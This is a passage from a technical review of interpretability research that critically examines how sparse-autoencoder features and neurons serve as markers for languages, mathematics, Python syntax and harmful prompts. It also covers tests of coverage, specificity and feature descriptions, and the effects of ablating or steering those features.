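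Ma and colleagues offer this only as a motivation for their experiments, since real SAEs learn their directions and don't start with a perfect set. The experiments used Cohen's $d$ to select features that separated reasoning from other text, in 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. In each combination, 45% to 90% of the selected features became active when the researchers inserted a few associated tokens into text without reasoning. FeatureFinder uses the same measure of effect size, so its mathematics features could have the same weakness.

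Another option is to train the dictionary on mathematics alone. *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (2025) describes an SAE with 2,048 features, trained on a small reasoning model's activations on 500 mathematics problems. After the SAE was trained, GPT-5 classified each reasoning step as reflection, backtracking or something else. Such a dictionary can help distinguish ways of doing mathematics, but it can't show which features mark mathematics itself, because its training data contains no other kind of text to compare it with.

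### Python neurons in a weight-sparse model

Python's syntax is much more clearly defined than "coding" is. FeatureFinder searched for syntax markers in a model from *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), in which Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix, which left about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has so few connections that the model can't easily spread a concept over many neurons, so a single neuron is more likely to work as a feature without an SAE.

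Marin-Llobet and Ferrando wrote 100 prompts for each of 16 kinds of syntax and treated the 4,096 MLP neurons in a layer as the candidates. They found marker neurons for all 16 and list eight of them, all in layer 0:

| Syntax | Neuron | Cohen's $d$ | Accuracy on new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try/except | 615 | 17.0 | 100% |
| Import statements | 2043 | 36.4 | 94% |
| Function calls | 4020 | 13.4 | 94% |
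| Semicolon ending | 3342 | 152.3 | 88% |
| Comments | 2082 | 72.3 | 75% |
| Class definitions | 831 | 60.6 | 69% |
| Double-quoted strings | 863 | 73.9 | not given |
| Single-quoted strings | 2790 | 13.7 | not given |

These effect sizes are very large. A neuron that fires at the same strength on 99 of the 100 prompts in its category and on none of the other 1,500 would have a $d$ just below 40. So would a neuron that fires at the same strength on all 100 and on one of the others. The neurons for comments and class definitions are well above 40, so they must have been close to perfect markers on the search prompts.

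Their accuracy on new prompts was only 75% and 69%. For this test, a language model wrote a hypothesis about what each neuron detects, then wrote prompts that should and shouldn't activate it. Some of the errors may therefore come from a poor hypothesis. But the drop also suggests that the search prompts within each category were very similar, and that a huge effect size on such prompts is weak evidence of how well a marker works on varied code.

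Mean accuracy was 75% over the 14 neurons tested, and 12 of them scored above 50%. The figures for individual neurons are rough because they seem to rest on only 16 prompts each, since all the accuracies listed are multiples of one sixteenth. If so, the class-definition neuron got 11 of 16 right, and random guessing would do at least that well about one time in ten.

The search also allowed a comparison with features found by hand. Gao and colleagues had worked out how their model closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark. The first MLP layer produces two signals at the opening mark. Signal 985 is positive for either kind of mark, while signal 460 is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head in layer 10 uses signal 985 to locate the opening mark and copies signal 460 to the end of the string, where it determines which mark the model predicts.

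Marin-Llobet and Ferrando count four neurons in this circuit that were found by hand (985, 460, 863 and 2790). FeatureFinder recovered 863 and 2790 as leading markers for double-quoted and single-quoted strings. They say FeatureFinder missed 985 because that neuron fires on both kinds of string and so doesn't distinguish them. This would explain why 985 was not the top marker, but not why it failed to qualify as a marker. If it fired equally on both kinds of string and on nothing else, its $d$ for each would be about 3.9, far above FeatureFinder's threshold of 0.3.

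A simpler explanation is that 985 was never among the candidates. Gao and colleagues call both 985 and 460 residual channels (coordinates of the residual stream) in the caption to their circuit diagram, but neurons in their main text. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando say much the same as the caption about 460, which they place outside the activations they measured. Its negative values fit this, because GELU, which produces this model's neuron activations, never goes below about −0.17. If the caption is right, FeatureFinder recovered both of the hand-found features that were among its candidates.

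The search took under two minutes, compared with about a day for a researcher. But it again started from labelled prompts, sorted into single-quoted and double-quoted strings, which is the same distinction the circuit makes. The researcher's day also included working out how the parts of the circuit connect, which FeatureFinder did not attempt.

Ordinary models are unlikely to be this easy to interpret. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) switched off single weights, had a language model describe the text on which each one mattered, and tested the descriptions on new text. The descriptions held up reliably for 15% of the nonzero weights they sampled from Gao and colleagues' model, but for only 0.4% in Pythia-70m, a small conventional model. Their test concerned weights rather than neurons.

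### Harmful prompts before and after instruction tuning

The best evidence that a label-free method can separate harmful content comes from exemplar partitioning. Rumbelow took 1,176 harmful prompts from five safety benchmarks and 1,176 ordinary ones from the Alpaca instruction dataset. The method grouped the prompts into regions by the activation at their final token, without using the labels. Rumbelow then measured the share of harmful prompts that fell in regions containing only harmful prompts.

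| Model | Before instruction tuning | After instruction tuning, best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2% to 23%, depending on the layer | 99% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | up to 53% in layers 10 to 14, 18% at the last layer | 100% |

Before tuning, when the models had been trained only to predict text, some harmful prompts already grouped by topic, but most shared regions with benign ones. After tuning, which trains a model to follow instructions and usually to refuse dangerous ones, harmful and benign prompts were almost completely separated. In Llama the separation stayed above 98% from layer 12 onwards, while in Gemma it peaked at layer 18 and then declined.

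Small regions can be wholly harmful by chance. If a harmful prompt shares its region with two others, the chance that both are also harmful is one in four. With ten others, the chance is about one in 1,000. Rumbelow checked for this by shuffling the labels among the prompts while keeping the regions fixed. The shares for the untuned models fell to almost zero, so region size didn't explain even their partial separation.

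Having more regions also tends to make them purer, but the effect of tuning remains when the numbers of regions are similar. At layer 13, the untuned Llama had 59 regions, and 38% of harmful prompts were in regions that contained only harmful prompts. At layer 10, the tuned version had 65 regions, and the share was 87%.

The harmful and benign prompts come from different datasets, which may differ in wording as well as harmfulness. Rumbelow therefore clustered the prompts by their words and word pairs alone, giving rare ones more weight. With 161 clusters, about as many as there were regions, 27% of the harmful prompts fell in clusters that contained only harmful prompts.

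This rules out the crudest explanation, but k-means on word counts is a weak baseline and can't detect a shared style that doesn't depend on particular words. The comparison with the untuned models is more convincing, because they received the same prompts and separated them far less well. Even so, the gap may exaggerate what tuning taught the models about harm. All the prompts were in chat format, and a tuned model must be ready to answer by the final token, so whether the request is harmful matters there. An untuned model might represent the same information at earlier tokens, which this experiment did not examine. Benign prompts containing alarming words would have been a harder test than Alpaca's.

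No single region is a good marker for harmful content in general. At its best layer, Gemma has 37 regions that contain only harmful prompts, averaging 31.5 prompts each, so a typical one covers less than 3% of the harmful set. Llama has 91, and a typical one covers about 1%. Together, each model's harmful-only regions cover nearly all of the harmful set, but Rumbelow needed the labels to know which regions to combine. These regions have perfect specificity by definition, but only on the prompts that formed them, and new benign prompts might fall in them.

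Many of the groupings match across the two tuned models. Rumbelow took the prompt that started each harmful region in Gemma, found the Llama region containing it, and checked whether the prompt that started that Llama region belonged to the original Gemma region. At the best layers, 25 of the 37 regions passed this test. When Rumbelow paired the prompts between the models at random, about three regions passed on average, and never more than 11. Averaged over all pairs of layers, the share of harmful regions that passed rose from 19% before tuning to 44% after it, while the share for all regions hardly changed.

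Models sometimes answer prompts that fall in wholly harmful regions. Gemma answered 34 of the harmful prompts, 32 of which were in such regions, and Llama answered 78, of which 75 were. The models had apparently separated these requests from benign ones and answered them anyway. Rumbelow concludes that such failures happen after the model has represented the harm, which fits earlier work that used labels and found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. A marker for harmful content therefore indicates what kind of request the model has received but doesn't reliably predict the response.

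### Naming the category instead of labelling examples

Two other methods need no labelled prompts, but someone has to put the category into words. Nalagatla and colleagues, who read only the signs of an activation's coordinates, define harm by a few words for weapons and violence. They look up the signs that each word produces by itself and keep the coordinates that separate these words from the rest of the vocabulary. If a coordinate is positive for a share $p^+$ of the harm words and a share $p^-$ of all other tokens, its score is

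$$\frac{1 + |p^+ - p^-|}{2}$$

and it needs at least 0.75. A coordinate that is positive for 90% of the harm words and 30% of other tokens scores 0.8, so it stays in. A prompt's harm score is then the share of these coordinates that have the expected sign at its last token, before the model has begun to answer.

Nalagatla and colleagues tested this on eight models and report that it separated harmful from benign prompts with an AUC of 0.93 to 0.99 within the first 12% of the layers. They also tested benign prompts with violent wording, such as a request to kill a runaway process. The AUC on these prompts reached 0.86 to 0.95 in seven of the models within the first 19%, and 0.79 in the eighth. They conclude that the signs reflect a prompt's intent as well as its violent words.

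Ten prompts per group is a small sample for that conclusion, and it gives an AUC of 0.93 a standard error of about 0.06. The headline range also uses the better of two depths for each model. At 12% depth alone, the AUC ranges from 0.81 to 0.99, with the lowest value from Mamba-2.8B, which scores 0.97 at 6% depth. The test with violent wording is still the right kind of test, and repeating it with several hundred prompts would take little effort. A larger set could also include fraud or malware, which a definition based on weapons and violence might miss.

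The same team ran a larger test on toxic language, this time with labels. They counted how often each coordinate was positive on toxic and on non-toxic text, then classified text by a vote across all the coordinates. The AUC peaked at 0.90 to 0.93, close to the 0.91 to 0.95 of a trained classifier with access to the full activations. The signs therefore carry most of the usable information about toxicity. But in Mistral 7B, the coordinates with the most weight pointed to a group of swear words. Much of the toxicity signal may therefore come from specific tokens, and testing it on text that is cruel but polite would help check this.

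LeVi, David and Fomin (2026), in *Unsupervised Features Mining via Activation Geometry*, name the category in a question. Their method, Mining via Activation Geometry (MAG), puts the same question before every prompt and reads the activation at the last token of the final layer. In its basic form, it then subtracts the activation for the prompt alone:

$$\Delta^Q(p) = m(Q \,\Vert\, p) - m(p)$$

Here $m$ is the activation, $p$ is the prompt and $Q \,\Vert\, p$ is the question followed by the prompt. The question might be whether an object can be found in the desert, or whether a prompt is malicious. The model's own yes-or-no answer is the label for training a classifier on the activations.

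This worked well on 80 everyday objects. For the desert question in Gemma 2 9B, using the difference instead of the plain activation raised the classifier's AUC for predicting the model's answer from 0.86 to 0.96. Results were much weaker for malicious prompts. LeVi and colleagues used about 1,800 prompts from 18 datasets, testing on each dataset in turn after training on the others. Putting the question in front raised the AUC only from 0.56 to 0.60 in Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.62 to 0.66 in Gemma. These scores are surprisingly low given that the model computes its yes or no from the same activation that the classifier receives. The classifier evidently learned patterns that didn't carry over from one dataset to the next.

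The labels are a bigger problem. The model's answer disagreed with the dataset's label on 951 of the 1,800 prompts for Llama and 979 for Gemma. A third model, Qwen 2.5 32B, classified only 15 as malicious. On the disputed prompts, the classifier matched the model's answer 69% of the time for Llama and 74% for Gemma. LeVi and colleagues present this as a success because they aim to capture the model's judgement rather than the dataset's. But a classifier that captures the model's judgement more closely also reproduces more of its mistakes, which makes it a less reliable marker of malicious prompts.

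Neither method is unsupervised in the sense of discovering a category, because both use labels at construction. The list of violent words is a small set of labels applied to words instead of texts. In MAG, the model supplies the labels after a person has chosen the question. Both methods could save a lot of annotation, especially for a category that has no dataset yet. But neither can find a category that nobody has thought to name, whereas Bricken and colleagues' dictionary did so with its base64 features. Rumbelow's regions come closer to discovery, since the algorithm had no information about which distinction mattered. But half of the prompts came from safety benchmarks, and the same method might divide prompts quite differently in ordinary traffic, where harmful requests are rare.

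## What a candidate marker responds to, and how much it misses

A feature that scores well in a search for French markers is more active on French prompts than on others. It might respond to French in general, to a few French words, or to subjects common in French texts, and it might stay inactive on much French text. Researchers can distinguish these possibilities by changing one property of the text and measuring the feature again.

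### Words or context

Deng and colleagues tested whether their language features respond only to words in the right language. They had GPT-4o write five simple sentences per language, each ending in a noun, and made eight variants of each sentence by replacing the noun with its equivalent in other languages. For example, one English sentence about a museum visit ends in "gallery" or "galería". They then measured the language features on the final noun, with and without the sentence before it.

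French and Korean nouns on their own barely activated the Spanish features of Gemma 2 2B at any layer. The same nouns activated those features more when they followed a Spanish sentence, though still less than Spanish nouns did. The Spanish sentence also made the French and Korean features less active on nouns in their own languages. Both changes were larger in deeper layers, and larger for French nouns than for Korean ones. Deng and colleagues found the same pattern with Japanese and Thai sentences, and in two larger models.

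Five sentences per language are too few to measure the size of the effect well, but the agreement across three models makes its direction fairly convincing. The noun was the same in both conditions, so the features can't be responding to it alone. They could still be responding to individual Spanish words earlier in the sentence, such as "la" or "que", because attention can carry information from those words to a noun several tokens later.

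### Language or alphabet

Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, removed a broader cue, the original script, by converting text in non-Latin scripts into Latin letters. A romanised Hindi sentence, for example, keeps the same words in the same order. They then ran SAE-LAPE, the search based on how often features fire, separately on the original and romanised text, and measured overlap as the number of features found in both versions divided by the number found in at least one.

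In Llama 3.2 1B, the overlap was typically below 0.3, and for SAE features it stayed low at every depth. Romanised text shared almost no features with English, so the model wasn't simply processing it as English. Removing the accents from romanised Hindi produced a largely different list of features. Verma and colleagues conclude that these features depend mainly on the written form of a language.

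The overlap may exaggerate this dependence, because it compares only the features that pass the search. With a threshold of 10% of tokens, a marker whose firing rate fell from 12% to 9% would drop off the list even though it still responded to the language. Automatic romanisation also differs from how Hindi speakers usually type in Latin letters, so the model may have seen little text like it. Measuring the coverage of the original Hindi markers on romanised Hindi would be a more direct test.

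Verma and colleagues also shuffled the words within each sentence and repeated the search. Languages with distinctive scripts, such as Thai, Korean and Russian, often had an overlap above 0.7 with the original list, while several languages in the Latin alphabet had a lower overlap. A Thai marker can respond to the alphabet, but a French one has to respond to something else, possibly including word order. French and Spanish are therefore better than Thai or Korean for testing whether a marker represents more than a script.

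### Language or culture

Andrylie and colleagues had GPT-4.1 describe each language marker from its 40 strongest examples. It described two Korean markers in much the same way, as features for King Sejong and the Korean alphabet. It described a Thai marker as "Thailand", a Portuguese one as "Brazil" and a Hindi one as "Pakistan". Andrylie and colleagues see these descriptions as signs that SAEs capture knowledge associated with each language.

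The descriptions must be incomplete, since every marker fired in at least 98% of the texts in its language. The search also used translated sentences, so the other languages covered much the same topics. The two Korean markers probably respond to Korean in general and most strongly to passages on Korean history. Testing them on a recipe written in Korean and an English biography of King Sejong would help show whether they respond to the language or the culture, since a language marker should fire on the recipe and a culture feature on the biography.

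The Turkish marker that also responds to Romance verb endings activates most strongly on those endings, not on Turkish. One Vietnamese marker similarly responds strongly to Cambodian place names. Raising the activation threshold for a feature like the Turkish marker could make it less specific, since this would remove weak activations on Turkish before strong ones on Spanish. The Arabic feature that Bricken and colleagues studied instead becomes more specific at higher activations. Specificity therefore needs measuring at several activation levels.

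### Mathematics or its vocabulary

A mathematics marker might respond only to symbols and stock phrases. Ma and colleagues developed a method to test reasoning features for similar behaviour. One of their datasets contains 1,000 hard mathematics problems with worked solutions. They tested the 100 features with the largest Cohen's $d$ for each combination of model, layer and dataset.

For each feature, they found the tokens that activated it most and inserted three of them into ordinary text, either at the start, scattered throughout or in place of random words. Other versions inserted short phrases, or tokens along with the words that usually precede them. They counted a feature as responding to inserted tokens if its activation rose by a $d$ of at least 0.2 in the most effective version, and 45% to 90% of features met this low threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, the share was 23% to 66%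 in the 14 main combinations.

Ma and colleagues then gave Gemini 3 Pro up to ten rounds to find counterexamples for features that had not responded to the insertions. It wrote text that contained no reasoning but might activate the feature, and paraphrases of reasoning text that might not activate it. For a feature with a maximum activation of 40, text without reasoning had to produce an activation above 20, and a paraphrase had to keep it below 2. None of the 248 features tested qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

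The test is strict, because a persistent adversary can probably find a few exceptions for almost any feature. A few exceptions also don't show how often the feature fails. Running the same procedure on a simple feature, such as one for Arabic script, would show whether any feature can pass. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a model could spread reasoning over many features, which a test of single features would miss.

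The method would be easy to apply to FeatureFinder's mathematics markers. One test would insert "=", "^" and "x" into an article about gardening, and another would rewrite "3x + 2 = 11" as "three times a number, plus two, is eleven". A feature that fires on the altered article but not on the reworded equation detects notation rather than mathematics. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report neither test for these features.

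Part of the problem may come from reading one token at a time. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) describes SAEs that work on chunks of text instead. One test used passages that involve backtracking, in which a writer abandons one line of reasoning and tries another, and removed the verbal cues. A chunk-level SAE still detected 66% of these passages, compared with under 5% for two token-level SAEs. The search for the backtracking feature used labelled passages, so the result is evidence that an SAE can contain such a feature, but not that the feature can be found without labels.

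### Splitting and absorption

A feature can respond to text because it is French and still miss much of the French text. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways this can happen.

The first is feature splitting, where a dictionary has several narrow features in place of a general one. One Gemma Scope dictionary has a feature for tokens that start with a lower-case "l" and another for those that start with a capital "L". A French feature might split into one for formal French and one for informal French. A researcher could still find both and combine them.

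Absorption is harder to notice, because the general feature still exists but goes silent wherever a narrower one takes over. Suppose that activations on French text contain a direction $u$ for French, and that French recipes also contain a direction $v$ for recipes. Both have length 1 and are at right angles. A tidy dictionary would have an entry for each and rebuild a French recipe as $u + v$, with both entries active. But the SAE could instead give the recipe entry the combined direction and leave the French entry off:

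| | French and recipe entries | Combined entry alone |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Active entries | 2 | 1 |
| Total activation, with directions of length 1 | 2 | 1.41 |

Training favours the combined entry whether it penalises the number of active entries or their total activation. If a fifth of French passages are recipes and the combined entry responds to them instead, the French feature covers at most 80% of French, with no loss of specificity. A researcher who tested it only on news articles could measure 100% coverage and miss the gap.

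Chanin and colleagues produced this pattern in a toy dataset with four features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one occurred only alongside another, the SAE learned an entry that combined the two, and the entry for the more general feature stayed off when both were present. In Gemma 2 2B, feature 6510 at layer 3 fires on most tokens that start with "s" but not on "short", where feature 1085 fires instead. Feature 1085 contains about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as feature 6510 but activates about five times as strongly, so it supplies a similar amount of that information.

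They found absorption in every SAE they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. They tested only first letters, so the rate for languages is unknown. But Deng and colleagues searched for language markers in some of the sparsest Gemma Scope dictionaries, where absorption should be relatively common. The Arabic feature that does not activate on "al-" could be another example of absorption.

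The original measure of absorption is conservative because it counts a case only if the general feature doesn't activate at all and one other feature clearly replaces it. It also doesn't work in the last third of Gemma 2 2B's layers. A later version in *SAEBench* (2025) works at every layer and detects partial absorption and absorption shared among several features.

The opposite can also happen, with specific features disappearing into a general one. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculate when this is the cheaper option. Suppose that $k$ related concepts are active at once, and each consists of a shared direction plus a part of its own with length $\alpha$, at right angles to everything else. With a penalty of $\lambda$ per active entry, representing each concept separately costs $k\lambda$. Using only the shared entry costs $\lambda$, plus a reconstruction error of $k\alpha^2$.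 The shared entry is therefore cheaper when

$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

When only one concept is active, the shared entry never replaces the separate ones. A token is rarely in both French and Spanish, so the formula gives little reason to expect a Romance-language feature to replace separate features for the two languages. The formula predicted the changeover to within 15% in all 30 synthetic cases that Zhang and colleagues tested, but an SAE trained on a real model may behave differently.

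One possible remedy is to build the hierarchy into the dictionary. Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) do this in *Tree SAE* by linking general and specific features during training. They report that their method finds such pairs much better than existing SAEs do. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) tested several SAE designs on images and found that good hierarchies are still hard to obtain.

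### Measuring coverage without labels

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested coverage without labels or feature descriptions. They showed a language model 15 snippets on which a feature fires, had it write ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new snippets activated the feature. In a dictionary of about a million features for Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 of the features they tested had high interpretability scores. Of these, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new snippets, including 23 that fired on a fifth or fewer.

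The new texts seem to have been fair tests. Human raters found 79% of the texts that failed to activate a feature indistinguishable from its real examples, and gave the same rating to 83% of the real examples themselves. Average coverage also fell as dictionaries became wider, which we would expect from absorption.

The 6% failure rate probably understates the problem. Tian and colleagues excluded 79% of the features they sampled because they were too rare or failed to fire on shortened versions of their own examples. The method also measures coverage only of text that resembles a feature's existing examples, so a feature for informal French could score 100% and still miss every legal document in French. To measure its coverage of French, researchers need French text collected without reference to the feature.

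### Testing the description

A bad description can make researchers overlook a good marker, so they also test how well a description predicts a feature's activity. In detection, a language model uses the description to predict whether the feature fires anywhere in a passage. In fuzzing, it predicts whether the feature fires on the highlighted words. Andrylie and colleagues used 100 passages per test, half of which activated the feature, and found median accuracies of 75% for detection and 76% for fuzzing.

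Precision, the share of predicted activations that were real, averaged 0.85. Recall, the share of real activations that the model predicted, averaged 0.64. At these rates, the model would find 32 of the 50 activating passages in a typical test and wrongly flag about six others. Recall was low because GPT-4.1 wrote the descriptions from strong examples, while the test also included weak ones. The low recall is therefore a shortcoming of the descriptions rather than the features, and it doesn't measure the marker's coverage.

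FeatureExplainer, FeatureFinder's companion program, tries to improve a description over several rounds. For each version, it writes prompts that should activate the feature and similar ones that shouldn't. It then ranks the versions on seven measures and averages the ranks:

| Measure | What it captures |
|---|---|
| Detection F1 | How well a language model uses the description to sort five activating and five non-activating prompts |
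| Fuzzing F1 | How often the model accepts one or two randomly highlighted tokens as the cause of activation |
| Surprisal AUROC | How much better the description fits activating prompts than others, as rated by the model |
| Embedding similarity | The same comparison, using a text-embedding model |
| Judge coherence | How well the description fits the strongest examples, as rated by the model |
| p-value | How strong the evidence is that the feature is more active on the prompts that should activate it |
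| Cohen's $d$ | The size of that difference |

F1 combines precision and recall and equals 1 only when both are perfect. Two measures have misleading names. "Fuzzing F1" is the share of yes answers, and "Surprisal AUROC" is a rescaled difference between average ratings. Highlighting random tokens also makes fuzzing hard to interpret, since "no" may be the right answer when the highlighted token is unrelated to the feature.

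Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's first case study is feature 9004 at layer 0. Its original description was about knowledge and understanding in technology and troubleshooting. All four refinements instead describe informal French in technology discussions. This is a real improvement, because someone searching the original descriptions for "French" would have missed the feature. The scores are less convincing:

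| Description | Detection F1 | Cohen's $d$ | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refinement 2 | 1.00 | 2.53 | 1.92 |
| Refinement 1 | 1.00 | 2.24 | 2.28 |
| Refinement 4 | 1.00 | 1.39 | 3.21 |
| Refinement 3 | 1.00 | −0.72 | 3.50 |
| Original | 0.89 | 0.00 | 4.07 |

The four refinements mean almost the same thing, but their effect sizes range from very large to negative. For refinement 3, the feature was more active on the prompts that shouldn't activate it than on those that should. The program writes new prompts for each description, and the p-values and effect sizes are consistent with a comparison of only about six prompts with six others. The scores therefore seem to depend heavily on which prompts the program happened to write.

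The detection scores may not measure the feature. The paper defines detection using prompts that do and don't activate the feature. But the original description has a $d$ of 0 and a p-value of 1, which suggests that the feature fired on none of its prompts. (If it had fired equally on both sets, this one-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.5.) In that case, there were no activating prompts to detect, yet the F1 is 0.89. Perhaps the program scored the model on which prompts were supposed to activate the feature. If so, a perfect score shows only that a language model can recognise prompts written to fit a description.

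That would also explain why both descriptions of feature 12773, "coding snippets and equations" and "medical research", have a perfect detection F1. They also tie on fuzzing and embedding similarity. The medical one is better on the two remaining measures based on a model's ratings, while the coding one is better on the p-value and Cohen's $d$. Its average rank is slightly better, at 2.29 against 2.57.

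The p-value and Cohen's $d$ measure much the same difference, so the ranking partly counts it twice. Leaving out either one would put the medical description first. The feature may still respond to several unrelated things, as Marin-Llobet and Ferrando concluded. But it would be a better test to compare both descriptions on the same set of coding, medical and ordinary prompts.

The overall results for refinement are also weaker than they look. A refined description ranked first for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. But each original description competed with up to four refinements. If all five were equally good and their scores varied independently, a refinement would win 80% of the time. The Gemini and Claude results are close to that. With GPT-4o mini, the original won nearly twice as often as chance would predict.

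The 80% benchmark is too high if the refinements tend to score alike. If all four were identical and as good as the original, they would win only half the time. Gemini and Claude may therefore have made some improvements, and GPT-4o mini may not have made the descriptions worse. Comparing only the final refinement with the original, on the same new prompts, would give a clearer answer.

### What a sensible marker should pass

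A feature that fails some of these tests may still be a good marker for something narrower, such as an alphabet. A marker for a whole category should pass all that apply:

- **Coverage:** A French marker fires on most French news, recipes, legal documents and chat, in samples that researchers chose without looking at the feature. A single kind of text could hide absorption.
- **Specificity:** It stays largely silent on Spanish and Italian, at high activation levels as well as low ones. The Turkish marker that fires most strongly on Romance verb endings would fail.
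- **Context:** It becomes more active on a foreign noun after a French sentence, as in the code-switching test.
- **Missing cues:** It still fires when the usual cues are gone. For a Hindi marker, the test is romanised Hindi, and for a mathematics marker, an equation written out in words.
- **Added cues:** It stays silent when someone inserts its most activating tokens into unrelated text, as Ma and colleagues did.
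- **Topic:** A Korean marker fires on a Korean recipe and not on an English biography of King Sejong.
- **Description:** Its description predicts its activations on new prompts better than rival descriptions do on the same prompts. Feature 12773 still needs this test.

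## What happens when a marker is removed or amplified

A feature can track French closely without affecting anything the model does. It may be a by-product of some other computation, or later layers may get the same information from elsewhere. To find out whether a marker affects the output, researchers remove or amplify it while the model runs and see what changes.

### Ablation and steering

Deng and colleagues ablate a feature by removing whatever part of an activation lies along its direction. If $\hat{d}$ is that direction, scaled to length 1, they replace each activation $x$ with

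$$x' = x - (\hat{d} \cdot x)\,\hat{d}$$

Steering adds a fixed amount of the direction instead. Andrylie and colleagues use

$$x' = x + \alpha\,z_{\max}\,d$$

where $z_{\max}$ is the feature's highest activation in their multilingual texts and $\alpha$ sets the strength. A positive $\alpha$ amplifies the feature and a negative one suppresses it.

Suppressing a feature this way differs from ablating it. The table illustrates the difference with a hypothetical French feature whose direction has length 1 and whose $z_{\max}$ is 30. It gives the size of the activation along that direction for two tokens.

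| | French token | Thai token |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 5 | 0 |
| After ablation | 0 | 0 |
| After steering with $\alpha = -0.2$ | −1 | −6 |

Ablation changes only the French token, so it may hurt the model's predictions more on French text simply because it removes more there. Steering moves the French and non-French tokens by the same amount. If predictions on French text are still hurt more, the difference must come from how the model responds to the change.

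### Removing language markers

Deng and colleagues ablated the top two features for each language, one layer at a time, in three models. The models' prediction loss rose much more on text in that language than on other text, although the effect varied considerably in size between layers. They don't report removing an equally large component in an unrelated direction from the activations on the same text, which would be a useful control.

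In some layers of Gemma 2 2B, removing the top two French features together raised the loss on French by more than the sum of the increases from removing each one separately. On Spanish and Japanese, the effect of removing both was about equal to the sum of the separate effects.

The synergy that Deng and colleagues describe between the French features may have a simple explanation. Suppose both features feed the same later computation, and the loss grows with the square of the disturbance to it. If removing either feature alone causes a disturbance of 1 and raises the loss by 1, removing both causes a disturbance of 2 and raises the loss by 4, twice the sum of the separate increases. One feature might also compensate when the other is missing. In either case, testing features one at a time would underestimate how much the model relies on them.

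Removing the French features barely changed the loss on Japanese but raised it substantially on Spanish in some layers. Deng and colleagues attribute the increase to a French feature that also ranks highly for Spanish, so the intervention supports the evidence from activations that the two languages share a feature.

Andrylie and colleagues suppressed all of a language's markers at once, across all 16 layers of Llama 3.2 1B, and measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The table shows the percentage increases in perplexity at $\alpha = -0.1$, calculated from the paper's figures.

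| Language suppressed | Features | Increase on that language | Largest increase on another language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 5 | 73% | 24% (Portuguese) |
| German | 13 | 9% | 4% (Turkish) |
| Italian | 18 | 317% | 17% (Bulgarian) |
| Russian | 26 | 5% | 7% (Bulgarian) |
| Japanese | 33 | 27% | 9% (Chinese) |

For every language except Russian and Chinese, 13 of the 15 tested, suppressing a language's markers caused the largest proportional increase on text in that language. Since every text received the same intervention, this is good evidence that most of these directions are related to their language in the model's processing. The number of markers is a poor guide to their influence, as suppressing five Spanish features did far more damage than suppressing 26 Russian ones.

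Suppressing language-specific neurons was less selective than suppressing SAE features. Suppressing the Hindi neurons raised perplexity by 5% on Hindi and 33% on Turkish. Suppressing the Hindi SAE features raised it by 210% on Hindi, but also by 45% on Turkish.

Amplifying the markers reversed the pattern. Amplifying the Italian features with $\alpha = 0.1$ slightly lowered perplexity on Italian but raised it from 18 to about 220 on French. Perplexity also rose sharply on Spanish and Portuguese, but by only 1.5 on Japanese. Perhaps the model is easier to push into Italian from French than from Japanese.

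Results differed on XWinograd, a comprehension test in which the model has to work out what a pronoun refers to and guessing gives about 50%. At $\alpha = -0.2$, suppressing the Japanese features in every layer cut accuracy on English from 81% to 52%. Suppressing the French features left accuracy on French at 65%. When Andrylie and colleagues suppressed features only in layers 3 to 13, most scores hardly changed. A marker can therefore affect how well a model predicts text in a language without affecting how well it understands that language, and strong suppression can damage abilities unrelated to the marker.

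### Switching the output language

Steering can also test whether changing a marker is enough to change what the model writes. In *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering* (2025), Chou, Liu and colleagues tried to make Gemma 2 models continue English prompts in Chinese, Japanese, Spanish or French. For each language, they used 1,000 translated sentence pairs to find the three features in each layer whose activations differed most from those for English. They then raised one feature's activation at one layer by its average difference between the two languages.

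They tested this on 500 English prompts, such as "Artificial intelligence is important because", and used fastText to identify the language of each continuation. For comparison, they asked the instruction-tuned version of the model to "Please generate in" the target language. These are the success rates for Gemma 2 9B:

| Target language | Steering one feature | Asking in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
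| Chinese | 97.8% | 35.6% |
| Japanese | 93.8% | 59.8% |
| Spanish | 88.8% | 78.6% |
| French | 85.2% | 62.6% |

The steering figures are for the best of 126 candidate features, three in each of 42 layers, apparently chosen on the same 500 prompts. If all 126 were equally good, picking the best would add only three or four percentage points by chance, so the effect is clearly real. But the figures don't show how well a typical language feature works, and steering in early layers had little effect.

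The prompting baseline is less convincing. Its success rate for Chinese was 36%, which suggests that the instruction was badly worded for this task. A clearer one might have done much better.

It is also uncertain how well steering preserves meaning. Chou and colleagues compared each continuation with its English prompt using a multilingual embedding model. Average similarity ranged from 0.40 for French to 0.51 for Chinese, with outputs in the wrong language counted as 0. Their baseline was the similarity between two unsteered English continuations of the same prompt, 0.46, but that compares two outputs rather than an output and a prompt. Some of their example outputs are also odd. When steered towards Chinese, the model continued "Replication in experiments ensures" with a multiple-choice exam that went on to ask about wind-farm equipment.

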